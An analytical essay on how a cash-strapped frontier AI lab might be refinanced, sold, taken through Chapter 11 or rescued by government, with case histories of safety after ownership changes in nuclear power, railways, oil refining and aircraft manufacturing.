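Suppose a lab last sold shares at a valuation of $1 trillion and now needs $50 billion. At the old price, it would give up about 5% of the company. The only willing investors value it at $450 billion, including their investment, so they would get about 11%. They also want a liquidation preference, a fixed sum they would receive before other shareholders if the lab were sold, set here at twice their investment. If the lab later sold for $120 billion, these investors would take $100 billion and everyone else would share $20 billion. Employees who had accepted shares as pay would have much less reason to stay.

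OpenAI's board would have to approve such a deal, and investors who wanted their own directors would need the Foundation to appoint them. The Foundation could refuse, but it would have little leverage if nobody else offered money. SoftBank used its leverage over OpenAI even in a good market. When it led a $40 billion round in 2025, its terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured, although the Foundation kept its power over the board.

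Anthropic could sell shares on the stock market, where thousands of separate buyers can't easily demand special terms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that issuing more ordinary shares would not erode the founders' majority. If Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the trust, an investor who insisted on ending its power would probably have to win over the founders and the employees.

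Some of the money promised to Anthropic might not arrive in a slump, when the company would need it most. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's funding also depends on milestones, according to Rijo. Anthropic has not disclosed the targets, so outsiders can't tell how bad a year would have to be before Google could withhold money.

Investors can also get what they want without voting rights. Lichtenberg compares the non-voting stakes in Anthropic to Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997. Microsoft paid $150 million for non-voting shares, and Apple agreed to make Microsoft's web browser the default on its computers. A cloud company that rescued a lab today might ask for cheaper models or a longer licence without seeking influence over the board.

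### A distressed merger

OpenAI's board would negotiate any sale, and the holders of a majority of the shares would normally have to approve it. Microsoft, SoftBank and the Foundation together own about 58%, so they could probably decide the vote. The Foundation could also replace directors who favoured a buyer it disliked.

Selling Anthropic would require the agreement of both the trust's directors and the founders. Amazon and Google could not outvote them but would have a lot of influence as suppliers and sales channels. A buyer that Amazon disliked would have to consider whether Amazon would promote Claude less after the sale.

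Public benefit status gives both boards some freedom to accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. Directors selling an ordinary Delaware company for cash must generally seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation may also weigh its public purpose, much as MCI's board accepted less from Verizon to please its customers. Courts have hardly tested how large a discount directors could accept. A company with three weeks of cash left might also have only one bidder.

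Once the deal closes, the buyer usually owns all the shares and can rewrite the charter. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company drop its public benefit status by a simple majority vote. The buyer could promise to keep the trust or the safety rules, but someone would need both the right and a reason to enforce that promise, and former shareholders, already paid, would rarely have a reason. While a company is independent, Delaware lets only fairly large shareholders, not customers or the public, sue directors for neglecting the public purpose.

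A lab could avoid most of this procedure with a licensing and hiring deal like Google's with Windsurf. The Foundation or trust would keep all its powers over the remaining company, but that company might no longer be a frontier lab.

### Chapter 11

A lab that could not raise money or find a buyer in time would probably file for Chapter 11, in roughly these steps:

1. The directors decide to file, so at both labs the Foundation's or the trust's appointees would have a large say. Creditors can also force a company into bankruptcy, and three of them with about $21,000 of undisputed unsecured claims between them are enough.
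2. The filing stops most creditors from collecting old debts or seizing property. Suppliers generally can't cancel a contract merely because the company has filed.
3. The lab must still pay for the computing power it uses from that day on. It usually borrows the money, and the judge can let the new lender rank ahead of older creditors. The lender often sets a deadline for selling the company.
4. The lab decides which contracts to keep and which to reject. A supplier with a rejected contract gets a claim for damages, which usually pays only cents on the dollar.
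5. The lab either auctions its assets with the judge's approval or proposes a plan to reorganise, on which creditors vote.

A new lender to a lab that has run out of money gains a great deal of influence. Chips already pledged to other lenders would be poor security, so the new lender would most likely be a company with its own reasons to keep the lab running. For OpenAI, the obvious candidate is Microsoft. If Microsoft set a 40-day deadline, rivals would have little time to inspect the code and arrange their own financing.

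Cloud companies might also be the largest ordinary creditors. Suppose an auction raises $60 billion, and the lab owes $10 billion to the new lender and $90 billion to everyone else, including $60 billion to two cloud companies for computing contracts it has rejected. The new lender is repaid in full, and the other creditors share the remaining $50 billion, or about 56 cents on the dollar. The two cloud companies get about $33 billion and the shareholders get nothing. If the lab tried to reorganise instead, its plan would normally need approval from creditors holding two-thirds of the debt in each affected class, so the two cloud companies could block it.

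Landlords would be in a weaker position, because Congress capped their claims at roughly one to three years of rent. Lawyers would probably spend months arguing over whether a data centre contract was a lease of property or a purchase of computing services. A judge can disregard a competitor's bad-faith votes, as one did when Dish Network bought the debts of the satellite company DBSD to take control of it.

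In 1985 an appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel a manufacturer's licence to use its metal-coating process. Congress responded in 1988 with a rule to protect licensees. If a bankrupt owner rejects a licence, the licensee can keep using the technology as it stood on the day of the bankruptcy filing for the rest of the licence's term, as long as it pays the agreed royalties, but it gets no updates. If OpenAI went bankrupt and rejected Microsoft's licence, Microsoft could therefore probably keep using the models that existed on that day but would have no right to later ones. Since models lose their lead within months, the rule would help Microsoft serve existing customers more than it would keep Microsoft at the frontier.

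The rule could still lower the lab's price, since the buyer would have to compete with Microsoft's copies. Courts disagree about whether an auction can end a licensee's rights. In the bankruptcy of the cupcake chain Crumbs Bake Shop, a New Jersey judge ruled in 2014 that licensees kept their rights unless they had agreed to give them up. A licensee that ignored the notice of a sale might still risk losing its rights.

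Licences that the lab has bought are harder to transfer. The owner of a copyright or patent can usually stop a bankrupt company from transferring a non-exclusive licence. A publisher that had licensed its archive to OpenAI might demand a new fee from the buyer, or refuse the transfer if it was suing the buyer.

A bankruptcy judge can approve a sale "free and clear", which gives the buyer the assets without most of the seller's debts and legal claims. In 2009, General Motors used such a sale to move its good factories and brands into a new company within 40 days, leaving many old liabilities behind. But in 2016 an appeals court let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company, because the old one had known of the defect and had not notified them of the sale in a way that let them object. A lab that hid a dangerous flaw in a model could expose its buyer to similar lawsuits.

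The charter would not pass to someone who bought only the assets. The Foundation or trust would still appoint directors, but after the sale their company would hold cash owed to creditors. The directors would have more influence before the sale, because courts generally let shareholders go on electing directors during Chapter 11 unless they clearly abuse the right. The directors could then favor a bidder with a good safety record, though they would have to persuade the judge that creditors would not lose much.

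A reorganisation would keep the company alive, but creditors would probably end up with the shares. A company that issues shares under a Chapter 11 plan must ban non-voting shares in its charter and distribute votes appropriately among its shareholders. Courts allow some flexibility, but it would be difficult to keep a founders' share with 50.1% of the vote and no economic value. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic while it is solvent, but vote on almost nothing. If they received new shares in a reorganisation for the money Anthropic owed them, those shares would presumably carry votes.

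### Making a buyer keep a promise

The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe shows how a statute and a sale contract can each bind a new owner. The company filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025, when it held the DNA data of about 15 million people. Bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that break a company's privacy policy, and the judge appointed an independent expert to examine the sale. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million and promised to honour the privacy policy and add new protections, and the judge approved its bid.

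Safety frameworks have no comparable protection. No bankruptcy rule makes a buyer of model weights keep the seller's limits on releasing them, and no official is responsible for raising the issue with the judge. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a buyer covered by the law could write a weaker one. The Delaware and California attorneys general could ask to be heard if OpenAI filed for bankruptcy, since they negotiated the conditions on its earlier reorganisation. Their strongest option would be to object to the sale before the judge approved it.

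### Who may lawfully buy

Companies must notify American competition authorities of any large merger. The authorities then normally have 30 days to decide whether to investigate further, or 15 days for a sale in bankruptcy. An investigation can last many months. A buyer can argue that the target would have failed anyway, but courts accept this only if failure is close, reorganisation under Chapter 11 is unrealistic, and the company has looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. If SpaceX or an investment fund offered to keep OpenAI running, Microsoft or Google would struggle to meet the last condition.

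The Federal Trade Commission's staff report of January 2025 is the fullest official study of the existing links between cloud companies and AI labs. The staff used compulsory orders to obtain documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to part of the labs' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclusive dealing. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled staff, make it costly for labs to change supplier, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the Commission's chairman the same month, dissented from part of the report.

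Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its arrangements give cloud providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which supports the worry about information. Lina Khan, who opened the Commission's inquiry, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

A former litigation official at the Federal Trade Commission expects little resistance to further deals. In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, the official contrasts the suit that stopped Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm with the government's clearance of Google's purchase of the security company Wiz. The official also warns against waiting to challenge deals. The Commission challenged Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp years after they were made, and lost the case in 2025. The official goes too far in writing that hyperscalers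 are taking controlling stakes in AI companies, since Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no votes. The argument is stronger if control means influence over a lab's chips and sales.

Foreign buyers face a separate review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies. The committee examines deals that would give a foreign investor control of an American business, as well as some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. It usually has up to 90 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. A bankruptcy judge cannot waive the review. The process would almost certainly stop a Chinese company from buying OpenAI, and it could delay even a friendly investor until after a lab had run out of cash.

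A passive stake in a lab can be sold without changing who controls the lab. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had bought about 8% of Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer belonged to Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The shares carried no votes, so the sale did not change control of Anthropic.

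### A government rescue

The government could prevent a sale by lending to a lab or guaranteeing its debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark after a public outcry. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote weeks later that AI investment accounted for half of American growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Matthew Scherer, quotes both remarks as early signs of a campaign for a bailout.

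Scherer expects the industry to argue that it deserves help because it is strategically important and its collapse would spread through the economy. He replies that AI is neither strategic nor vital to the economy, that technology companies are not like banks, and that governments have better ways to help people hurt by a crash. He also thinks a rescue would encourage companies to take bigger risks next time.

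The objection about risk-taking is strong, but the claim that AI lacks strategic importance now looks weak. By late 2026 the US government had fought Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude and put export controls on one of the company's models, and officials were worrying about AI-assisted attacks on banks and airlines. Even if a model is strategically important, though, the government could let the lab's shareholders lose everything and still make sure that the weights went to someone able to guard them.

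In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, who wrote Vanderbilt's paper on an AI crash, gives a more precise reason to refuse a lab a bailout. Governments rescue banks because frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank in days by withdrawing their savings, and "there's no such thing as a bank run on an OpenAI". His argument is weaker where pension funds and life insurers are concerned, because they have lent heavily for data centres, often through funds that disclose little, and he admits he doesn't know how much. Large losses on those loans would be a reason to help savers or insurers, but not necessarily a lab.

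A rescue might also take forms that few people call a bailout. Ramzanali worries about overpriced government contracts and tax breaks for data centres. Between 30 and 40 states offer these tax breaks, and Missouri exempts a data centre from all state and local sales tax if its owner invests $25 million and creates ten jobs. Subsidies like these need no emergency vote and usually carry no safety conditions.

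Ramzanali would rather have the government buy failed data centres cheaply for public use. The Energy Department already runs its own data centres, and the National Science Foundation has a programme that shares computing time among researchers. Ramzanali also wants a new regulator for large digital companies. He thinks Congress should debate such plans before a crash, because many of the more ambitious ideas for reforming finance after 2008 came years too late.

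His plan concentrates on buildings and computing power. It would leave open who gets the lab's weights and research staff, and a public cloud might not have anyone able to keep a stolen copy of a frontier model off the internet. The General Motors bankruptcy offers one way to fill the gap. The Treasury financed it, took about 61% of the new company and replaced the chief executive. A government that financed a lab's Chapter 11 case could likewise require the buyer to protect the weights, keep the safety team and accept outside testing. This could be expensive, as taxpayers lost about $11 billion on General Motors. The loan would also give the government great power over a frontier lab, and officials might use that power to demand fewer limits on military use instead of these protections.

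## Whether safety practice survived changes of owner in other industries

A failed AI lab's safety framework would survive a sale only if the new owner wanted it or some authority required it. Nuclear reactors, railways, oil refineries and aircraft factories have all passed to new owners, and in several cases people closely examined what happened to safety afterwards. The evidence on reactors is by far the best, because economists could compare plants that changed owners with plants that did not. Most public evidence on the other industries comes from official inquiries that followed serious failures.

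### Reactors sold around 2000

Until the late 1990s, utilities owned most American nuclear reactors, and state regulators set electricity prices high enough to cover the utilities' costs. Several states then opened their electricity markets to competition. About half of the reactors went to independent producers, which sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to run the plants better.

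Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two halves of the industry. She used four measures of trouble:

- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that point to a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions, the regulator's penalties for more serious violations
- the radiation dose that workers received

Her method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at the sold plants with the change at the others. Suppose, in invented numbers, that the reactors due for sale averaged 1.0 initiating events a year before the sales and 0.5 afterwards, while the unsold reactors went from 1.0 to 0.7 over the same years. The drop of 0.3 at the unsold reactors is treated as industry-wide improvement, so only the remaining 0.2 of the drop at the sold reactors counts as an effect of the sales. This removes the effect of changes common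 to all plants, such as the new inspection system that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, introduced in 2000.

Hausman wrote in an article for the London School of Economics that all four measures improved at the sold plants relative to the unsold ones. The sold plants were also producing more electricity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) linked the sales and the accompanying mergers among owners to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter reactor shutdowns. A plant that produces 10% more electricity with the same number of events has about 9% fewer events per unit of electricity.

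Hausman called her estimates noisy, because unsafe events are rare. If fifty reactors averaged one event each per year, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about seven, the square root of 50. A 20% improvement would mean ten fewer events a year, which would barely stand out in one year but would over a decade. If only one reactor in ten had a fire each year, a 20% improvement would reduce the total from about five fires to four.

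Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai later reran the analysis of initiating events in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After they corrected what they saw as problems of method and data, the effect became much smaller. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008, it was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded in a short *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. The dispute is about whether the sales made the plants safer. Neither side found that the sales made the plants more dangerous, which was the original fear.

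Hausman's explanation is that an accident immediately costs a competitive owner money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in $960,000 a day, and shutting it down saves little except some fuel. A utility with guaranteed prices could often pass much of that loss on to its customers. The new owners therefore had a strong reason to maintain equipment well enough to keep the regulator from closing the plant.

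She attached three caveats, and each bears on AI:

1. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Her four measures presumably rise and fall with it, but a plant could have fewer small faults and still be exposed to a rare, enormous one.
2. The result depends on a strict regulator that can shut unsafe plants. A company's losses in a catastrophe stop at what the company owns, far below the public's losses, so its own interest in safety is too weak.
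3. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has less future profit to protect and might skip repairs.

In several of the sales, a utility only moved its reactor to a sister company in the same group, so the plant lost its guaranteed prices but kept the same parent company. Even when the buyer was outside the group, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to approve the transfer of the operating licence, with its safety conditions. Reactor operators hold licences for a particular plant, and federal inspectors work full time at every site. A new owner therefore had little room to change safety practice immediately. Most sellers were also solvent, so this is evidence about orderly sales in a reasonably healthy industry.

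Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, notes that deregulation let American trucking companies and airlines use their capacity more fully, which is a gain in efficiency, not safety. An older study of American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. Deregulation is not the same as a change of owner, though the two often happened together.

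### Railway mergers in the 1990s

The Burlington Northern and the Santa Fe merged in 1995 to form BNSF. A year later, Union Pacific bought the Southern Pacific, which the Supreme Court had made Harriman's group give up in 1912. *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control* (1998) describes what happened next. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, wrote it with the Surface Transportation Board, which decides whether railways may merge.

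After merging with Southern Pacific, Union Pacific cut 1,500 or more jobs while traffic was growing. Trains backed up across Texas, and overworked crews and supervisors tried to clear them. The company had paid experienced Southern Pacific employees to leave, and it sent its own crews onto lines whose rules they had not learned. Dispatchers lacked training, the two companies' databases were incompatible, and managers failed to carry out drug and alcohol tests as Union Pacific's own programme required. Five employees died in accidents in the summer of 1997, and injuries rose 9% in 1998, according to the later rule in the Federal Register (2002).

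The AI equivalent of those retirement payments would be generous severance for a failed lab's safety staff, after which the buyer's own staff would run the lab's models. The new staff would have the written procedures, but few would know which procedures mattered most.

BNSF's worst accident came in February 1996, when a freight train derailed at Cajon Pass in California. The conductor and the brakeman died, hazardous cargo burned, and a major highway closed for two days. Trains on the pass carried a device on the last car that lets the engineer apply the brakes from the rear. On many trains the device could not communicate with the locomotive, but nobody had told the company's top managers. The safety agency blamed this poor communication between the field and headquarters, and said a proper safety plan might have fixed it. It also traced the misuse of the devices to Burlington Northern's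 practices before the merger. The merger may therefore have delayed the discovery of a fault that already existed.

Other BNSF problems did come from joining two companies. After the merger, the railway told staff to identify trains by the initials BNSF and the locomotive's number. Some locomotives from the two former railways had the same number, so two trains could have the same name. Crews also worked under two sets of rules, sometimes on lines they did not know.

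The agencies had a reason to present the mergers in a bad light, because they wanted to justify a new regulation. In one of their examples, the Wisconsin Central took over a neighbour that had lost many of its staff, and put managers to work repairing track and driving trains. The agencies described its accident rate as static, although by their own figures it fell almost a quarter, from 13.79 to 10.54 per million train miles. Their account of Union Pacific is more convincing, because the job cuts, the lack of training and the congestion are consistent with one another and the company itself lost a lot of money.

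### Safety integration plans

When CSX and Norfolk Southern applied to divide Conrail, the safety agency found that they had no detailed plan for doing it safely. It asked the merger board to require one from each railroad, and the board approved the deal in 1998 after both had submitted one. A year after the split, inspectors found that computer problems had left trains running without proper documents for hazardous cargo. They also asked for more advanced safety training and for steps to keep experienced staff at the terminals. The two chief executives told the merger board that they had run into operational and safety problems despite the plans.

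In 2002 the agencies made such plans compulsory for mergers between the largest railways, and for mergers that join a large railway's operations with those of a medium-sized one. The Federal Register sets out the procedure:

1. The railways apply to the merger board and file a proposed safety integration plan 60 days later.
2. The safety agency judges whether the plan provides "a reasonable assurance of safety" and sends the board its comments.
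3. The board decides whether to allow the merger. If it accepts the plan, it makes compliance a condition of approval.
4. The merged railway must follow the plan. The safety agency monitors it, can take enforcement action if it departs from the plan, and tells the board when the integration is complete.

Railways objected that the rule gave the safety agency a veto over mergers. Guilford Transportation Industries argued that merging railways needed no such rule because they already knew that unsafe operations cost money. The agency replied that it had no veto and that any large railway could easily meet the standard. That reply also shows the rule's weakness, because a company made to think through each step in advance can still carry out a sound plan badly.

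The latest plan is for Union Pacific's proposed $85 billion merger with Norfolk Southern, which would create the first railway under one owner from coast to coast. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's *Safety Integration Plan* (2026), a revised version filed on 30 April, runs to more than 160 pages and covers the twelve subjects that the rule requires:

| Area | Subjects |
|---|---|
| People | Corporate culture, training, personnel staffing |
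| Running trains | Operating practices, dispatching, signals and train control |
| Equipment and track | Locomotives and cars, track and bridges, road crossings |
| Other | Hazardous materials, capital investment, compatibility of information systems |

Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern expect to integrate their railways over three years. Under their plan, each will keep its own safety programmes until the companies have compared them and prepared the switch. For example, engineers will keep separate certification systems until a single one is ready. In most areas, the combined railway will adopt the programme of Union Pacific, the buyer, with additions from Norfolk Southern. The companies forecast that they will create more than twice as many safety-related jobs as they remove in the first three years.

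Many employees distrust these promises. Two unions that represent more than half of the workers oppose the merger, partly on safety grounds (Funk, *Over half the workers in the $85 billion Union Pacific/Northern Southern railroads*, 2025). SMART-TD, the country's largest rail union, supports it (Bloomberg Law, *Unions Split as Freight Rail Merger Reaches Critical Juncture*, 2026). Opponents point out that federal inspectors began to assess Union Pacific's safety culture in 2024 and stopped after two weeks (see the union commentary *UP's Promises Not Worth the Paper They're Written On*, Railway Track & Structures). The inspectors said that employees had been coached on how to answer. Union Pacific said it had been trying to prepare them for the interviews. Its integration plan cites a different assessment from the same year, which the company ran with an outside firm.

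The Surface Transportation Board paused the merger case on 28 May and asked for more information, according to its *STB Orders UP-NS Merger Applicants to Make Employee Data Public* (2026). The companies supplied it in late July, and a coalition of opponents responded in BLET's *More Paperwork Cannot Fix a Merger That Would Raise Costs, Cut Competition*. In a September letter from Rep. Hoyle's office (2026), members of Congress urged the board to examine the effects on staffing and safety. Whatever the board decides, the procedure has already made the two companies publish their plans for each safety programme and given employees and outsiders time to dispute them.

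### Three accidents and how to read them

The next three histories are all of companies that had disasters, so they cannot show how often a takeover leads to one. Suppose takeovers had no effect on the risk of disaster and half of all companies had been taken over. About half of the disaster reports would still describe a company that had been taken over, and companies that were taken over and stayed safe would have no report. The inquiries can show how a particular practice decayed and whether the decay began before the new owner arrived.

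### Lac-Mégantic

In January 2003 Rail World, run by Edward Burkhardt, the former head of the Wisconsin Central, bought several small railways in Maine and Quebec out of bankruptcy. They became the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic. The line through the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic had belonged to Canadian Pacific until 1996, so Rail World was its third owner in seven years.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs the accident. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic. Parking there was the railway's usual practice, according to the board's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer set hand brakes on seven vehicles at the front and tested them while the locomotives' air brakes were still on, so the test could not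 show whether the hand brakes would hold the train by themselves. The lead locomotive was smoking, but the engineer and a dispatcher agreed to leave it until morning.

The locomotive caught fire that night. Firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions, so its compressor stopped supplying the air brakes. Air was leaking from the brakes about an hour after the engineer had gone to a hotel, and the train began to roll at around one in the morning. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the centre of town. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

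The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB identifies systemic problems leading to Lac-Mégantic train accident* (2014) attributes the accident to "a multitude of factors", and Claims Journal (2014) counts 18 in the final report. They include a weak safety culture, poor training, too few government audits and tank cars that gave too little protection. Poor locomotive maintenance and too few hand brakes were the immediate causes, according to Railway Age's *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster*. The board calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes.

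The takeover is not on the list, and some evidence suggests that much of the old practice carried over. The engineer had joined Canadian Pacific in 1980, stayed through both changes of owner, and knew the route from hundreds of trips. But this experience did not protect the town, because the railway had changed. The company had begun running some trains with one person instead of two, and the engineer had made about 20 of some 60 eastbound trips alone in the previous year. The track was officially rated for 40 miles an hour, but its poor condition limited trains to 25, and to 10 in places.

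The railway drew up a written system for managing safety in 2002 but started to put it into effect only in 2010. By 2013 the company still had no functioning way to manage risks, according to the board's findings as reported in Fire Fighting in Canada's *Safety measures to blame for Lac-Megantic tragedy* (2014). Transport Canada, the regulator, could have found this out years earlier if it had audited the railway properly.

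A shortage of money plausibly explains the worn track and smaller crews, and a company formed from a bankrupt one often starts short of money. Other explanations are at least as strong. Crude oil traffic had grown very quickly, the regulator had allowed one-person crews, and an established railway with the same brake rules might also have lost control of the train. The company had only about C$25 million of liability insurance, a small fraction of the damage. Hausman's second caveat applies almost exactly, because the owner had far less at risk than the town did.

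American rules would not have helped this railway. The first version of the safety integration rule covered large start-ups as well as mergers, but the final version, which took effect nine months before Rail World's purchase, left start-ups out. American inspectors would in any case have had no authority over the Quebec line. The railway went bankrupt after the disaster, and the investment firm Fortress restarted it under another name. Canadian Pacific bought it in 2020, regaining the line it had given up in 1996.

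### Texas City

BP agreed to merge with Amoco in August 1998, during a slump that brought oil down towards $10 a barrel. The merger gave BP a large refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, a tower there overfilled while workers were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. The tower released flammable liquid into the open air, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, blamed every level of BP's organisation. Soon after the merger, BP's chief executive had ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25%. The refinery then cut the number of control room operators for that part of the plant from two to one, and in 2003 gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch. It also cut training. An internal review in 2003 recommended a second operator during start-ups, but the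 refinery never acted on it. On the day of the explosion, one operator was relying on a gauge that showed less than nine feet of liquid in the tower, when the true level reached 158 feet.

BP had plenty of warning. Its own reports described the refinery's equipment as "in complete decline" in 2002 and linked this to a decade of maintenance cuts. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed the risk that the site would kill someone within 12 to 18 months as a key risk. BP's executives had meanwhile asked the refineries for another 25% cut. Managers tried to improve safety, but they concentrated on slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Injury figures showed progress there, but they were a poor guide to the chance of an explosion.

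The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on cuts "by Amoco and then BP", so the takeover is only part of the explanation. BP inherited poor safety practices and made them worse. Maintenance spending fell through the 1990s under Amoco, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. In 1994 the refinery promised to review the equipment that later released the flammable liquid, but never finished. A required study of pressure relief for the tower that overfilled was 13 years overdue by 2005, so the deadline had passed under Amoco. The tower's faulty level gauge was set using data sheets that probably dated from 1975.

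BP rejected the emphasis on money. A spokesman told EHS Today, in *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*, that the company's own accident report did not name budget decisions as a root cause. But several of BP's internal reports linked cuts to safety, which weakens that defence. Weak enforcement is a second rival explanation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, had a rule that would probably have prevented the accident if the refinery had followed it. But the agency concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rare disasters, according to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*.

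A third possibility is that the problem was how BP managed refineries generally. An independent panel found serious safety deficiencies at all five of BP's American refineries. BP had acquired two of them with Amoco and two with Arco, which it bought in 2000, and its American business had owned the fifth before either deal. At Grangemouth in Scotland, an old BP site, company officials concluded that cost targets had contributed to three serious incidents in 2000. Amoco's refinery might therefore have been safer under an owner with different management practices.

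The Chemical Safety Board recommended that companies carry out a safety review before a merger, a reorganisation or a budget cut, much as they already had to before changing equipment. An AI lab's new owner could do the same before cutting the computing power for safety tests or the number of people who monitor its models.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Boeing was the stronger company when it bought McDonnell Douglas in August 1997 for about $13 billion in shares. McDonnell Douglas had lost most of its airliner business to Boeing and Airbus, and in November 1996 the Pentagon had eliminated it from the competition to build a major new fighter jet. But many people at Boeing came to feel that the weaker firm had taken over the stronger one. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from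 Seattle, where it built its airliners, to Chicago. Stonecipher said in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture so that it ran like a business instead of a great engineering firm.

Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and the pilots could not recover. The journalist Peter Robison argues in *Flying Blind* (2021) that Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas helped lead to the crashes by giving financial targets priority over engineering.

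The fullest American inquiry, by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, reported in September 2020 and did not include the merger among its five main themes. The committee blamed pressure to match Airbus's new A320neo on cost and schedule, faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, and Boeing's concealment of information from regulators and airlines. It also blamed a system in which Boeing employees approved much of the aircraft's design on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. In a 2016 survey that the committee published, 39% of those employees who replied reported undue pressure. Boeing had also promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a financial reason to play down the new software.

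Those findings are compatible with Robison's argument but don't establish it. More than twenty years passed between the merger and the first crash. Boeing also had serious design failures before the merger, such as the rudder fault that American investigators blamed for 737 crashes in 1991 and 1994 that killed 157 people. The 787, the first airliner that the merged company designed from scratch, carried passengers for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash, in India in 2025. Competition from Airbus would have put pressure on any management, and the FAA's decision to delegate more of its work had little to do with who ran Boeing.

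The blowout of a door panel on a 737 MAX in January 2024 is a better-documented failure of daily practice. Workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts, and nobody had recorded the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight in the factory, and the FAA for ineffective inspections. The departure of many experienced workers during the pandemic explains more of this failure than Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas does.

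The Boeing case is weak evidence that the merger caused the crashes, but it raises a possibility that the other cases leave out, which is that safety practice can change at the buyer as well as at the company it buys. If a careful hyperscaler took over a failed lab and put the lab's leaders in charge of all its AI work, the hyperscaler's own habits might change.

### What separated the better handovers from the worse

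| Case | The regulator | Owner's gain from avoiding a stoppage | Staff | Planning before the handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Approved each licence transfer, inspected daily, could shut a plant | Large and immediate | Licensed operators tied to the plant | The licence and its conditions passed to the buyer |
| Union Pacific and Southern Pacific | Had safety rules, but no plan to enforce | Large, as the congestion showed | Experienced staff paid to leave | Poor |
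| Division of Conrail | Approved and monitored plans | Large | Some knowledge lost at terminals | Detailed, with some problems anyway |
| Montreal, Maine & Atlantic | Rarely audited | Small next to the harm it could do | Veteran engineers, smaller crews | Safety system on paper for eight years |
| Texas City | Had a suitable rule and seldom enforced it | Real, but annual budgets came first | Control room staff halved, training cut | No safety review of the cuts |
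| Boeing | Delegated much of the work to Boeing | Enormous, but only after the crashes | New leaders from the company it bought | Not a theme of the inquiry |

Among these cases, an active regulator made the clearest difference. All six had safety rules. At Texas City and on the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic, nobody checked often enough to notice that the owner was ignoring them. The reactors had inspectors on site, and their owners believed the regulator was willing to shut the reactors down.

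The second column works only together with the first. A reactor owner gains from good maintenance because the regulator will stop an unsafe reactor, often over a fault that has hurt nobody, so small lapses cost money within days. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but only years after the decisions that caused it. An owner who sees no penalty until after a disaster can easily believe that the savings have no downside. Guilford is right that unsafe operations cost money, but this gives a company much less reason to be careful when the costs are rare and late.

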